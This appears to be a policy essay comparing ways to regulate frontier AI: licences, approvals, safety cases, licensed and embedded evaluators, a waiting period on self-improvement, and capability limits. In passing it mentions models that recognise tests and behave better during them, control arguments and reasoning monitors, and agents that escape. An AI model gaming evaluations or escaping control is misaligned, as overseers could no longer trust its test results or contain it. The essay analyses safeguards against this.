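Licences apply to companies, unlike approvals, which apply to products. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI work and could revoke those licences. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and that models can spread. They proposed safety standards, a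 duty to register and report, and enforcement, possibly through licensing. They also warned that licensing could slow innovation and help established companies.

Under a licensing law, a developer might have to show that it could protect its models from theft and test them properly before it began a large training run. The licence would state when the developer had to stop, much as a reactor's technical specifications do. Just Security published a proposal to license individual training runs above a set amount of computing, and to let companies use the largest chip clusters only after a risk assessment. A few firms make the necessary chips, so a regulator could find out who was able to attempt such a run. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, since better methods let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computing.

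In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation, under which a product can be released only if the government permits it based on the results of required experiments. They doubted that simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI, because a regulator would struggle to define the product, nobody can list all the possible harms, the harms may spread beyond the user, and several companies may share in building one system. They thought better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

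A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and a customer can connect it to new tools, which makes it hard to define the product being approved. If every change needs a fresh approval, the developer can't quickly repair a weak safeguard, but if few changes need one, the developer could get approval for a limited version and make it more capable afterwards.

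Requiring approval before sale also doesn't cover the developer's use of the model in its own research. A 30-day review delays each model's release but need not slow development, because the company can work on the next model while officials test the current one.

### Safety cases and licensed testers

If the law required a safety case, the regulator would look for flaws in the developer's argument that its model is safe. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model will behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The first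 argument becomes harder to make as models improve, so developers will have to rely more on the other three, which are harder to prove.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, as the restart conditions at Davis-Besse did, and the regulator doesn't have to write a detailed rule for every new technique. But the document can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about Amodei's proposal for mandatory risk assessments. He can't see how to specify a report that a reluctant developer would find hard to game.

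On 10 June, two days before the government acted against Fable 5, Amodei also called for mandatory tests by outsiders of models above a threshold of computing power. He wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He based the proposal on the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs.

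Amodei's November proposal went further. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could then block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei also asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, a condition the Fable 5 order would not have met.

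Whether licensed testers can be trusted depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded a limit on airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

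Gujarat's auditors measured smoke, which is much easier than measuring how an AI model might behave. But AI auditors would face the same conflict of interest, and lawmakers could copy the remedy at little cost. The White House Accord instead lets each company hire its own auditor.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host a permanent team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do so voluntarily. Amodei wants a law requiring it of all frontier developers, partly because the public could be at risk if one company defects.

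Bank supervisors already work in a similar way. Examiners at the largest American banks spend much of their time with one institution, and a bank may not refuse them its records. A law giving AI evaluators the same right to records would settle the disputes over trade secrets that have so far limited their access. It would also have to require evaluators to keep those secrets and bar them from joining a rival developer soon afterwards.

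Supervisors with access to a company may still fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough on them. An AI evaluator without the power to stop a launch would need a quick way to reach an official with that power, and the official would need a deadline for responding.

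### A waiting period between generations

Amodei also proposes a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days.

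Suppose a developer needs *D* days of research to build its next model with its existing tools, and the new model would make this research *k* times as fast. If the developer must wait *w* days before using the new model, and *w* is less than *D*, the next generation takes

T = w + (D − w)/k

days. The table shows the result when *D* is 180.

| Waiting period | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
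|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The rule has little effect while AI gives researchers only modest help, but a much larger effect if AI begins to do most of their work. However fast the new model is, the next generation can arrive before the waiting period ends only if researchers could have built it in that time with the old tools. The waiting period can therefore appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, since its drawbacks are smaller if progress turns out to be slow.

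Enforcement would be difficult. A developer could release many small upgrades, none of which counted as a major advance, or call its capability research ordinary product work. An inspector would need records of which models the researchers used and for what.

### Limits on capability

In an essay on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common limit on capability until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say what the first limit would be or when it would begin. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published "in awhile".

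Pachocki wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* points in a test text, its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. GPT-4 was therefore about as uncertain as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

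Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know which ones, and he did not propose that range as the limit. The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was large in practice but only 0.08 on this scale, so small measurement errors would matter. Developers also use different data, and training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing the loss measured earlier. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

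A limit that stops training would restrict internal use as well as sales. It resembles the growth caps that regulators placed on Wells Fargo and Boeing, except that those regulators could count assets and aircraft. The condition for lifting the limit would also be hard to define. One of Pachocki's examples of such a condition is a replacement for the current method of monitoring models, which involves checking their written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

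His plan is an agreement among companies, but competitors who agree to restrict what they develop may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month, Reuters reported. A statute could remove the antitrust risk and bind companies that refused to join. Amodei's last principle is close to Pachocki's. According to WPXI, he wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

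### How the proposals compare

The entries on appeals partly reflect how older regulators work, because few of the AI proposals deal with appeals in detail.

| Proposal | Does it reach internal use? | Who sets the standard? | How fast can it act? | Can a company appeal? | Evidence from older industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review (June order) | Only if the company agrees | Security agencies, in secret | Up to 30 days before wider access, with no power to stop it | It has no order to appeal against | Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC acted |
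| Industry-funded body | Not in Hassabis's outline | The body, under federal oversight | Within 30 days | Undecided | FINRA; reactor operators' peer reviews |
| Developer's licence | Yes, if its conditions do | Regulator | At once if a stated trigger occurs | Usually | Davis-Besse and Peach Bottom |
| Approval before release | No | Regulator | Before the first sale | Usually | FDA reviews and their deadlines |
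| Safety case | Yes, if the law requires one that early | Regulator sets the goal; company makes the argument | Before the stage it covers | Depends on the law | Offshore oil; the Nimrod |
| Licensed tests with power to block | Yes, in Amodei's November version | Government | Before training or release | Amodei asks for a defined process | Gujarat's auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | The law, or the company's policy | They can see faults at once but need someone else to act | Only against a later order | Resident inspectors; Silicon Valley Bank |
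| Waiting period | Yes, for research on new models | Legislature | Automatically | Over which models count | No close parallel |
| Capability limit | Yes | Companies by agreement, or a legislature | Once someone measures the model | Undecided | Caps on Wells Fargo and Boeing |

Several of these would work better together. Embedded evaluators could verify a waiting period, for example, and a licence could give their findings consequences.

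Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that Trump would veto any AI regulation, and that a veto-proof bipartisan majority was possible but unlikely. A weak federal law could do more harm than good if it stopped states from enforcing stronger ones. According to Lotz, Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Some legislators want much stricter rules than any in the table. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

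### Would strict rules protect the largest companies?

Most of these proposals come from companies that already have large safety teams. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that mandatory tests would cost Anthropic little, because it already does similar work, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers, leaving Anthropic with less competition.

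A high threshold would address much of this concern by exempting small developers, as California's law largely does. Any company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for tests. But a threshold based only on computing power will cover smaller organisations as chips become cheaper, unless the regulator raises it.

The large companies could gain a more lasting advantage by writing the standards. The July plan would have given AI and financial companies a larger role in setting them jointly. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that no money from AI companies should fund defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead help pay for shared testing equipment.

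### Tests that nobody fully trusts

The science of AI evaluation is not settled. Models reach the maximum score on tests, testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a system can change after testing. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If testers run 100,000 realistic trials and see no dangerous failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 100,000. If the model then carries out ten million tasks a week, it could still fail dangerously up to 300 times a week. Even that limit is unreliable if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

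Karnofsky (2024), who has since joined Anthropic, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that premature rules could be badly designed, while waiting for mature research could take decades. He proposed that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, with policymakers encouraging the revisions. His proposal is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but the experience of 2026 shows its limits, since companies can revise a practice by weakening it. A law could let companies change their methods but require a regulator's consent to any lower standard.

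Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects on society to unfold over decades and argue that, if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Their argument counts against a permanent ban and, to a lesser extent, a fixed capability limit. It counts much less against incident reports and embedded evaluators, which would produce the evidence needed to settle the disagreement. Rules that respond to an observed event, such as a duty to suspend an agent that has escaped, also depend less on good tests.

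### Foreign and open-weight rivals

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American models. According to Claims Journal, Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through its push for government approval. A delay in the United States would help a Chinese rival catch up, and the rival might take fewer precautions.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a 90-day delay would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead, and a rule that delayed every generation of models could eventually eliminate it. He would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and measures against theft and against training a model on a rival's answers. These measures might slow Chinese developers too, especially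 those that learn from American models, but nobody can say by how much.

No regulator can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so any check has to come before publication. American law could stop an American company from publishing the files, but not a Chinese one. If strict rules led customers to switch to foreign open models with weaker safeguards, part of the safety benefit would disappear.

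### A power that officials could misuse

A government that can block dangerous models can also punish a company it dislikes or extract favours from one it likes. After the Fable 5 order, an adviser to several developers told Politico that companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, called the process "almost vibes-based". Making the regulator independent may not solve this in the United States, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court backed Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member, as PYMNTS reported.

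An article from the Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then put them into law. The criteria would define the capabilities that trigger a review, distinguish an ordinary bug from a national security emergency, and set a notice period and a right of appeal. The details of some tests could stay secret.

Congress would also divide the work among agencies. CAISI, the testing body, would review models, the export control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding, and the government's cybersecurity agency would supply data on threats. The thresholds for review would not depend on what companies volunteered, so companies would have less reason to hide faults.

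The third reform would require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it could suspend public access to a model in an emergency. It would have to send the finding to committees of Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

The government published no evidence of ongoing harm from Fable 5, so this test might have blocked that order. The 30-day limit alone would have changed nothing, since the model was available again in less than three weeks. But a test of ongoing harm is too strict for a danger that could do its worst damage immediately, because officials would have to wait until the damage had begun. A better standard would also allow an order based on written evidence of a serious and imminent danger, with a quick hearing afterwards.

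### Can a regulator find enough experts?

The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Khan said the administration had not hired the experts it needed. The European Commission's AI Office has a similar shortage. Private companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models and pay far more than governments do.

The number of reviews would be manageable. If six developers each released six frontier models a year, a regulator would have 36 to examine. At 30 days each, about three reviews would be under way at any time, so a few dozen good testers might be enough. Checking internal use would take more people, because staff would have to be present all year.

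Industry fees could pay for those salaries, as they do at the NRC and the FDA. Hassabis's plan relies on industry money for staff and computing power. The FDA's experience suggests the law should not make this funding depend on how quickly the regulator decides. Licensed private testers could do some of the testing, but the regulator would still need its own experts to repeat a sample of their tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.
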